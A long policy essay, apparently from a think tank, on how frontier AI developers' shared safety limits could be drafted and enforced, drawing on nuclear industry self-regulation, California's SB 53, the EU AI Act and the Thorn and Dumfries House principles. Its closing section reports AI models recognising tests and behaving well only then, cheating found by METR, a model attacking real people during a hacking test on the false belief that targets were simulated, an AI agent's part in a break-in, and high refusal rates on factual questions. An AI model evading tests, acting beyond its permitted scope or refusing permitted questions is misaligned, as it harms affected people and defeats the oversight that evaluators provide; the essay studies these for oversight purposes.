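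The companies have a financial reason to accept this. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Each can owe about $160 million per reactor for another operator's mistake, whereas companies in most industries share only the bad publicity.

Property insurance gives nuclear plants another reason to belong to INPO. One company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides essentially all the property cover for US nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). Insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Jack Devanney, a commentator and strong critic of the official regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

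INPO can also give its findings on a plant to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox write that it had done so twice by the time of their study, and that one of those cases ended in an order to shut down. In 1991 the congressional watchdog GAO found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC has since left some oversight of training to INPO.

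The results look good. US reactors produced under 60% of their possible output in 1980 and produce over 90% today, and the country hasn't had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because operators also gained experience and federal rules became stricter over the same years. It has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

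Only one of nine newcomers in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some companies say it is too early to commit. An adviser to one start-up told Camacho that INPO's model might not suit small reactors.

### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
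|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required | Regular visits by INPO's inspectors | Audits promised under the accord |
| Penalty for poor results | Expulsion, never used | Costlier insurance or referral to the regulator | None in the accord |
| Cost of another company's accident | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation and a share of the bill | Damage to reputation and perhaps new laws |
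| Regulator behind the scheme | Existing pollution laws, with no formal role in the programme | The NRC, which can shut a plant | No US agency with a general power to stop a model's release |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong |

Like the nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, so their leaders can know one another and notice who is missing from a meeting. They also share some exposure to a rival's accident, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But a scandal at one developer can also send its customers to the others. Nuclear utilities could rarely gain customers this way, because most had local monopolies when they founded INPO.

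The developers also don't insure one another. A law could make each pay part of the bill for a catastrophe that another company's model caused, which would give them all a reason to demand inspections. The amount would be hard to set because nobody can say how much damage a copied or misused model might do, whereas insurers know the location and size of every nuclear reactor. If the payments were too small, companies would have little reason to care, and if they were too large, they could bankrupt careful companies along with the careless one.

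The most important thing missing from the SAFA founders' plan is federal oversight. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge a company's performance. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, saw such a body as an addition to strong federal regulation.

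### How a promise acquires legal force

A company that advertises a voluntary promise and then breaks it may violate laws against misleading consumers, which the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under its law against deceptive practices. The state accuses them of hiding serious risks and suppressing safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state has to prove these allegations.

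Deception law is easier to apply to a precise statement of fact than to a promise to "take safety seriously". At the federal level, a first offence often ends in an order to stop the deceptive conduct, with fines only if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the order.

OpenAI has a further obligation because it began as a charity. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that the company's charitable mission requires it to make AI safe and that they would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). Few of its competitors have a similar history, so such obligations can't support an industry-wide limit.

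#### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that exceeds its revenue and computing thresholds to publish its own framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, protects its model weights and uses outside testers. The company may not make materially false statements about its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

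This is a real change from the Seoul commitments, but companies keep much of the control. They write the framework and can weaken it, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They also have an incentive to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break. A $1 million fine is only 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The bill's maximum fine was $10 million before legislators cut it, according to a California Assembly analysis.

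The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". If a company and its critics can't agree on what the framework requires, a court may find it hard to decide whether the company complied.

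The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap, this one in mandatory reporting. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states said that the company's agent carried out more than 17,000 actions in the attack. Yet California said that the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reports, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophe counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Legislators had narrowed some categories during drafting to cover only incidents that caused actual harm.

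OpenAI had originally opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request suggests that a company's view of regulation can change quickly after an accident. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation at the time.

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors, published in November 2026, reviews the year since SB 53 passed. They note that risks once thought hypothetical are now documented, including models breaking into outside databases. They call the law a critical first step and want California to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They wrote the report to guide officials through the law's next stages, so it is better evidence of what the law still lacks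 than of how well companies have obeyed it.

The computing threshold leaves another gap, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. Each year from January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. California will also begin publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents, but without naming the companies.

#### Other states and the European Union

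On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). California's legislators had added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while those closer to existing industry practice became law.

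This gives voluntary promises some value even when companies keep them badly, since legislators can later turn them into law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that companies' existing practices can become the standard. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 covers things the major developers already claimed to do.

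A stronger law, the AI Act, backs the EU code of practice. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU rules also cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any US state law does. To fine a company, the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act itself, not just a departure from the code.

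#### Contracts and government purchasing

A customer can put a safety promise into a contract. A hospital, for example, could require a developer to report security incidents within two days and let an auditor see the records, and could keep the right to cancel if the developer refuses. This requires no new law, but usually only the customer can enforce the contract, not a person harmed by a stranger's use of the same model.

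Government purchasing can have a wider effect, because agencies buy on a large scale and suppliers face special penalties for making false claims to them. Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that lies about meeting a contract's requirements can owe three times the government's loss. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and a related firm agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had failed to meet cybersecurity rules in its contracts. A shared AI limit could be enforced in the same way if agencies wrote it into contracts in terms an auditor could test.

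#### Pending proposals

Neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act, which would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, had become US law by early December 2026. Australia's plan for six safety duties is still a proposal.

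## How an independent think tank can help set the limits

An independent think tank doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than a developer to write a vague rule. It can find a problem, collect evidence, get rival companies to talk to each other, draft a limit, propose a threshold and revise the text later, but it can't make anyone adopt the limit.

Two recent efforts went very differently. In 2024, the nonprofits All Tech Is Human and Thorn, which also builds detection software, persuaded large developers to accept principles against AI-generated child abuse images. In December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation published ten much broader principles after talks prompted by King Charles III.

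### Finding a problem

In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied abuse of online services, received a tip that another researcher had noticed worrying keywords in the image captions of LAION-5B (Fortune, 2023). This public dataset was a list of billions of image addresses and captions that the nonprofit LAION had collected from the web. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

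Thiel couldn't look through the images himself, because there were too many and possessing the illegal ones is a crime. He relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that turns an image into a numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the abuse material. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where it could.

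The resulting report, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), appeared that December. It identified 3,226 suspected instances of abuse material, fewer than one image in a million, and outsiders validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. A spot check of 100,000 random entries would probably have found nothing, so a limit that only required developers to sample their data would have missed the problem.

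LAION took the dataset down and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Developers who had downloaded the images still had them and had already trained models on them.

Outsiders are often better placed to publish such a finding. A company that discovers abuse images in its own training data may have to report them, retrain a model and explain itself to customers. An industry body needs its members' consent to publish something that embarrasses one of them. A government investigator can demand the data but usually needs a reason to suspect a particular company. 404 Media found that LAION's own leaders had known such images might be in the dataset.

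But Thiel could search LAION-5B only because it was public. Most frontier developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't run the same check without permission. This kind of research therefore exposes problems at the developers that share the most, which may lead others to share less.

### Gathering evidence

A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and legal adult pornography can combine the two, so the Stanford finding did not prove that the abuse images made image generators dangerous. The Stanford report acknowledged this, but said that the abuse images probably still had some influence and that repeated copies could lead a model to reproduce images of particular victims. A limit based on this evidence needs to require developers to remove known abuse images and to avoid training any one model on both pictures of children and sexual material.

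A think tank can collect evidence from several companies and from people they rarely consult, such as staff at abuse hotlines. A developer knows its own model better than anyone, but it can't see whether a rival's model has the same faults. The think tank's weakness is that, from the companies, it sees only what they publish or choose to hand over.

The *International AI Safety Report* collects evidence on a much larger scale. About a hundred experts write it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by people nominated by some thirty countries and several international organisations. It summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, so a company can accept its account of a risk without accepting a particular remedy. Its November 2025 update notes, for example, that attackers may need relatively few resources to corrupt a model of any size through its training data,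 and that companies mark AI-generated content inconsistently. Both findings give rival companies a starting point for a shared limit.

Government support gives this report a standing that a private think tank would struggle to match. But the report has to cover the whole field, so it can't supply the detailed measurements that a specific rule requires.

### Bringing rivals together

Thorn and All Tech Is Human had begun drafting before Stanford published its finding. They set up a working group with leading developers in July 2023, according to their *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST. The LAION-5B report gave the group hard evidence for a rule on training data while the members were still writing.

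The two nonprofits could invite companies that don't belong to the same industry groups. Hugging Face, Stability AI and Civitai, which hosts image models that its users upload, all took part. None of the three is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but a limit on abusive images would achieve little without companies that distribute open models. A government could also have invited them all, but companies may speak less freely to officials because an admission made in a meeting could lead to an investigation.

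Staff from competing companies worked together in this group. That carried little risk under competition law, because the material is illegal and no honest company wants to sell it. When a limit affects lawful products, a think tank can consult the rivals separately. It could use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. The organiser sends every expert the same questions, circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and asks everyone to reconsider. After two or three rounds, the organiser can publish a draft for anyone to adopt or reject.

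Anonymity offers little protection when only three or four developers answer, because each can exclude its own reply and guess who gave the others. The organiser should therefore leave launch dates and commercial plans out of the questions. The organiser also can't pass offers between companies, since a court could treat an agreement reached through an intermediary like any other.

### Drafting the limit

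Thorn's principles follow a model through development, release and maintenance, with three duties at each stage:

- **Development:** Companies source training data responsibly and protect it from abuse material, test their models repeatedly for this kind of misuse, and make it possible to trace AI-generated images to their source.
- **Release:** They guard their products against abusive content and conduct, host models responsibly, and encourage other developers to build in the same protections.
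- **Maintenance:** They keep their services from spreading harmful tools, invest in research, and fight abuse material on their platforms.

These duties cover both data and outputs, which few other shared pledges do. They are still broad, but a longer paper sets out specific measures for meeting them. Thorn (2024) lists Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Civitai, Hugging Face, Inflection, Metaphysic, Stability AI and the outsourcing company Teleperformance as co-writers. According to Thorn, the paper also has recommendations for search engines and social networks because they can help people find abusive models.

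The launch announcement in April 2024 listed nine companies: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Amazon joined the same month, and Invoke, which makes image software, joined in July. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the text without being named as co-writers. Hugging Face helped write the paper but is not on Thorn's list of committed companies.

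Companies could commit to the principles alone or to the detailed measures as well, according to Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025). This choice is useful to any drafter because, if every company must accept every sentence, the most reluctant one decides how demanding the text will be. With two levels, the drafters can keep the demanding version and let the public see which companies have declined it.

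METR, the evaluator, helped Anthropic develop the first safety framework in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which it has updated several times since 2024, puts passages from different companies' frameworks side by side under headings that include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on release and conditions for halting development. Rivals can use those headings as common terms, and readers can easily see which topics a company's framework doesn't cover.

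Similar wording can hide large differences, though, as it does in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's biology thresholds. METR's comparison also covers what companies have written rather than what they have done. And METR tests some of these companies' models, so it depends on their cooperation for that work.

### Choosing a threshold

Companies tend to choose thresholds that their own models can meet, and an industry body is under pressure to choose one that all its members can meet. A legislature has the authority to set a threshold but is slow to change it. A think tank can publish several candidate thresholds, show the burden each would impose, and explain its choice.

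Suppose a training set has a billion images, and 1,000 of them show abuse and don't match any known image. A developer can look for them with an automatic classifier and choose how sensitive it is.

| Setting | Abuse images caught | Abuse images missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 950 | 50 | About 1,000,000 |
| Strict | 800 | 200 | About 10,000 |

If the developer only deletes what the classifier flags, the sensitive setting is clearly better, because the developer loses just 0.1% of the data. If the developer has to report every flagged image to a child-protection centre, the same setting would overwhelm the centre with false alarms, and fewer than one report in a thousand would be genuine. A good rule would therefore require deletion at the sensitive setting and reporting only after a stronger check. To get from the phrase "responsibly source training data"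 to a rule this specific, a drafter needs error rates from real classifiers on real data, which the companies hold.

Testing a model's outputs also raises a legal problem, because a tester who produces an abuse image may have committed a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law so that authorised bodies could run such tests, but a think tank cannot grant that authorisation.

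The Thorn principles have no pass mark for outputs. AILuminate, the common safety test, comes closer to having one because its grades depend on the share of answers that break its standard. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks by July 2026, but even these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

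Setting a threshold also requires a judgement about how much harm to accept. Everyone agrees that the answer is zero for known abuse images, but people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about how much to accept from help with virology. A think tank has no more right than anyone else to decide that.

### Revising it

Thorn asked the signatories to report on their progress, which gives it information to use when a rule needs changing. It recommended reports every three months, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to that, as Portnoff explains in *Report #3*. The eight larger signatories agreed to report once a year. Thorn published its summary of their first annual report, *Safety by Design*, in October 2025, 18 months after the launch.

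The quarterly reports openly record where companies made no progress. Metaphysic, which makes visual effects, said it had checked all its training data and found no abuse material, but it reported no new progress in October 2024 or January 2025. Civitai also reported no new progress in October 2024, and blamed other priorities. By January it had removed 183 models that users had optimised for making abuse images and banned 17,436 accounts. Thorn (2025) still listed much of the same unfinished work as in July, including checks on models before Civitai hosts them and comparisons with verified lists of abuse images.

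The companies' figures are hard to interpret. Invoke reported 73 abusive prompts to NCMEC in its first report and 2,822 in its second. Between the two reports, it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own, so the increase may mean better detection rather than more abuse. A useful report would also include the total number of prompts and an estimate of how many abusive ones the filter misses. Thorn did not verify any of the companies' figures.

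Thorn then put every company that chose to take part on an annual reporting schedule. This saves work, but the field changes a lot in a year, and a company can now leave a known fault unfixed for longer before it has to disclose it publicly.

An outside body can revise a rule without asking a legislature or waiting for every member of an industry group to agree, but only if it survives long enough. By the middle of 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory had lost its founding director and its research manager. Whether such a body can follow up on its work for years depends largely on how it funds that work.

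### The Dumfries House Principles

The second effort began on 17 September 2026, when the King met AI leaders at Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Scotland. Stan (2026) reports in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* that Politico had put the guest list at about 30. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister. The King asked them to consider what "fundamental principles" should guide the technology, according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026).

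Ditchley could offer a king as host, which few think tanks can do. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that a palace invitation has a certain cachet, and that Britain can convene such talks partly because it is not competing with the United States and China for the lead. Ditchley had also helped run a discussion before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit that included Chinese participants, whom an American industry group would have found harder to invite.

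Ditchley then ran confidential talks through the autumn and published the result at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles, which run as follows in slightly shortened form:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
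4. Power brings responsibility and should be accountable.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are ultimate.
6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling and dignified work.
10. AI can and should improve education for the young and the disadvantaged.

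Accounts differ on what the companies agreed to. The Ditchley Foundation says people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, contributed to the principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the principles as "developed with" several of these companies. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says the document has no list of signatories.

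The most that all these accounts support about all six companies is that they took part. OpenAI went further. Its executive George Osborne said "we welcome" the principles in a statement included in Ditchley's announcement. Hassabis praised them as an important contribution but didn't commit Google to any particular action. The announcement has no similar statement from Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon, and doesn't name Meta or xAI.

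LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Ditchley's description strongly suggests that they are voluntary, because the foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. It offers the principles as values and limits against which people can judge their choices.

The five-page document adds practical implications under each heading, and a few are specific. Faisal reports that only a human may decide to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom. According to Thesis9, people should also be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions on health, justice, education and security. An inspector could check whether a hospital follows either rule. Both rules apply mainly to organisations that use AI, but a developer could include them in its usage policy.

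The second principle is much harder to apply. Five days before the Scottish meeting, Dario Amodei had called for the whole industry to limit its pace. At the meeting, Huang argued that each company should hold back its own unsafe products. Both could endorse "prudence at the frontier" without changing their positions.

| | Thorn principles, 2024 | Dumfries House Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One kind of harm, with duties for each stage and a paper of detailed measures | Ten broad aims, with some specific rules beneath them |
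| Testability | An auditor could check how a company screens its data, but the principles set no pass mark | An inspector could check the rules on human decisions, but most of the rest is a matter of opinion |
| Follow-up | Public progress reports, which Thorn does not verify | No reporting duty or compliance body |

The Thorn principles are much closer to a shared limit than Ditchley's short statement of values. Their subject was easier, since child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere and child-protection groups already had lists of them. Ditchley was trying to find common ground on the whole future of AI among people who disagree about it, and its statement may have been the most it could get in under three months. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said the next steps would have to be deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and testing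 and monitoring systems as they change.

### Objections to rules from outside

A think tank is not accountable to voters, but its proposals can become law. California turned the safety framework, an idea that METR had helped develop, into a legal duty within about two years. Companies and legislators are free to reject a think tank's proposals, but this is a less convincing defence of its role once a proposal has been adopted. A public consultation before adoption would let people object while the text is still easy to change.

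Private talks also tend to produce vague texts, because any participant can object to a sentence and broad phrases offend nobody. The King mentioned "robust debate" and occasional disagreement over the Dumfries House text, but the published principles don't show what the disagreements were. A think tank can avoid some of this by publishing the rejected options along with the agreed ones, or by offering two levels of commitment, as Thorn did. Either approach could reduce participation, since a company may stay away if it expects its refusal to be published.

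Companies get good publicity on the day they sign and may do little afterwards. 404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* described the signatories of the Thorn pledge as enabling the images they had promised to fight. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads an international association for safe AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. Thesis9 argues, in partial defence of such pledges, that a published text gives journalists and regulators something to quote when a company does the opposite. This worked to some extent with Civitai, whose unfinished tasks anyone can follow from one report to the next. It will work less well with the Dumfries House Principles unless someone starts keeping a record. A convenor could also delay the signing ceremony until each company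 has filed its first report.

Finally, the people with the most at stake may be missing. According to the King's Foundation, civil society took part at Dumfries House (D'Cruz, 2026, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*), but the later talks were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much influence those groups had. Absent companies matter too. xAI was not on Thorn's list in March 2025, and its chatbot Grok later produced sexualised images of minors. A think tank can't force such a company to attend, but it can publish a limit precise enough for anyone to test the company's product against it.

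## How outsiders can check that a limit is kept

Even a precise limit needs outsiders to check whether companies keep it, and to do so quickly, because rivals that discover breaches late can do little to make one another comply. How much outsiders can learn depends on their access. Anyone can read a company's published documents or question its chatbot. Outsiders need the company's permission to test an unreleased model. They also need permission to look through its records, unless a law compels the company to open them. Incident reports and staff disclosures can reveal things no inspector thought to ask about, but outsiders can't choose when they arrive.

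### Reading public documents

Documents show what a company has promised and whether it has changed the promise. A reader can check whether a usage policy contains a shared ban on some output, and whether the company has published the required test results. Privacy terms show whether a company still promises not to train on certain chats, but they don't show what it actually trained on. Web archives keep old versions of these pages, so readers can compare them with the current ones to see whether a company has weakened a rule.

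The Future of Life Institute does this kind of reading on a large scale for its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent the companies 35 questions, and five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

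Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The most useful finding for shared limits is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

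The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It did not try to grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A company could also keep every shared limit and still get a D. Of the 37 indicators, one rewards companies for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence.

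### Testing the public product

A tester with an ordinary account needs only one reply that breaks an output limit to prove a violation. If the tester finds no such reply, the result is harder to interpret, because the tester may not have asked often enough.

Suppose a model breaks the rule in a fraction p of its replies. The chance that n independent prompts all get acceptable replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, the tester has to bring that figure down to 5%, which takes

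n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Share of replies that break the rule | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a breach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

The formula also gives an upper limit on the breach rate when a test finds no breaches. If 3,000 prompts produce none, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. That may not be good enough for a popular product. If customers send a million relevant requests a day, a model that breaks the rule once in 100,000 replies gives ten harmful answers a day, and a tester with 3,000 prompts has only a 3% chance of seeing a breach.

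Luck also affects whether a model passes a test. The invented biology test from earlier has 2,000 harmful requests and allows at most two seriously helpful answers. A model that gives such answers at exactly the permitted rate of 0.1% would fail about a third of the time. A model with twice that rate would pass about a quarter of the time, and one with three times that rate about 6% of the time. Anyone who wants to punish a company for failing should retest first or use a much larger test.

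Large tests are much easier to run than to grade. Specialists would need 10,000 hours to grade 300,000 replies at two minutes each, so a program has to read them first. If it wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable replies, the specialists still have about 3,000 to read, which takes them 100 hours, and they find perhaps three real breaches. If the program also misses one breach in five, the tester needs a quarter more prompts to find the same number of breaches.

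Estimating how often a model breaks a limit requires independent prompts that resemble the requests the limit covers, and testers rarely have those. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times. If the model treats every wording of a question alike, the 3,000 prompts provide no more information than 100 would, and finding no breaches only rules out a rate above 3%. Experts can find breaches faster by choosing prompts they expect to work, but the share that succeed no longer estimates how often ordinary users get a harmful answer.

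Attackers can choose their prompts and keep trying. If a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 1,000 requests, someone who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. For a limit on help with weapons, the number of attempts a determined person needs to get a harmful reply is probably a better measure than the average rate.

Companies also change models and filters without renaming the product. A clean result applies only to the version on sale that day, so a tester can't combine this month's 3,000 prompts with last month's and report a single test of 6,000. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state the conditions under which they apply and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

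Testers need many more prompts if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it breaks the rule once in 1,000 replies to real users, but recognises nine test prompts in ten and answers all of those properly. The tester then sees one breach in 10,000 replies, and needs about 30,000 prompts instead of 3,000 to be likely to find one. If the model recognises every test and answers properly, no number of prompts will reveal a breach.

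A company could also program its filters to recognise the tester's account. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests, and researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. Testers can similarly check chatbots through ordinary accounts that the company can't connect with them, though some companies' terms forbid unsolicited safety testing.

### Why training data is harder to check

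A model doesn't contain a list of the texts it was trained on. If it recites a long passage word for word without searching the web, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, but the company may have found it in a licensed archive or on someone else's site. Failure to recite the passage proves very little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. Researchers have tried to use a model's word probabilities to tell whether it was trained on a given text, but on large models their tests have often done little better than guessing.

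Website owners can plant a test sentence to help detect whether an AI model was trained on their pages. An owner makes up 1,000 random sentences, publishes one on pages marked as off-limits to AI training, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, she measures how well it predicts each sentence. If the model wasn't trained on the published sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will rank first.

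The trick usually works only if the sentence appears many times in the training data. It also requires word probabilities, which many companies don't provide. A company that filters out odd repeated text will unintentionally remove the evidence. Even a positive result doesn't show which crawler fetched the page.

Limits on the use and storage of users' chats are even harder to check. A tester can opt out of training, type a distinctive sentence into a chat, and later check whether a new model reproduces it, but a model will seldom memorise text that appears only once in its training data. Outsiders also cannot see whether a company has deleted a chat when it promised to, and a company could break a storage limit for years without any effect on the product.

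One kind of data limit affects a model's outputs. If a company has filtered out texts on enhancing pathogens, its model should do poorly on specialist questions about the subject. A tester can ask 400 such questions with four possible answers each. Guessing would get about 100 right on average, and between roughly 83 and 117 in 95% of such tests. A score of 160 would therefore mean that the model has learned something about the subject, though perhaps from ordinary textbooks that the filter was right to leave in. A low score is weaker evidence, since a model can withhold answers it has learned.

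### Testing before release and without safeguards

With a company's help, testers can use models that the public can't, or switch off a model's filters to see how it behaves without them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. The models were already on sale, but each company relaxed some of the safeguards on its own models for the tests. Both published their results that August.

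Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at keeping their confidential instructions secret, but worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their rules. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes.

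Rival companies are skilled testers with a motive to find faults, but they may also go easy on each other because each expects the same treatment in return. Each company wrote its own tests, so the two sets of results can't be combined into a ranking. Neither saw the other's training data, so the exercise didn't cover limits on that data.

Testing before release gives a company time to repair or withhold the model. When METR, the outside evaluator, tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's reasoning, the text the model produces on the way to an answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions intended to rule out other ways the results might mislead. Access to the reasoning also helps when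 models recognise that they are being tested, because testers can count how often the reasoning mentions a test.

A test that went wrong in July 2026 showed how hard such reasoning can be to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model acted against real people unconnected to the test. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. AISI (2026) reported that nobody came to real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, 13 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

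*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers then re-created the test in simulation and studied how the model acted and how it answered questions about the test's scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less marked results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the scene as a simulation.

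Newer models did better in testing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Two expert organisations with special access couldn't settle whether a better result meant a safer model, so a shared limit shouldn't depend on a single test score.

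The safeguards were also off, so the test measured the model rather than the product. A company could keep an output limit in its product and still fail such a test, and that failure would matter to anyone worried about stolen weights.

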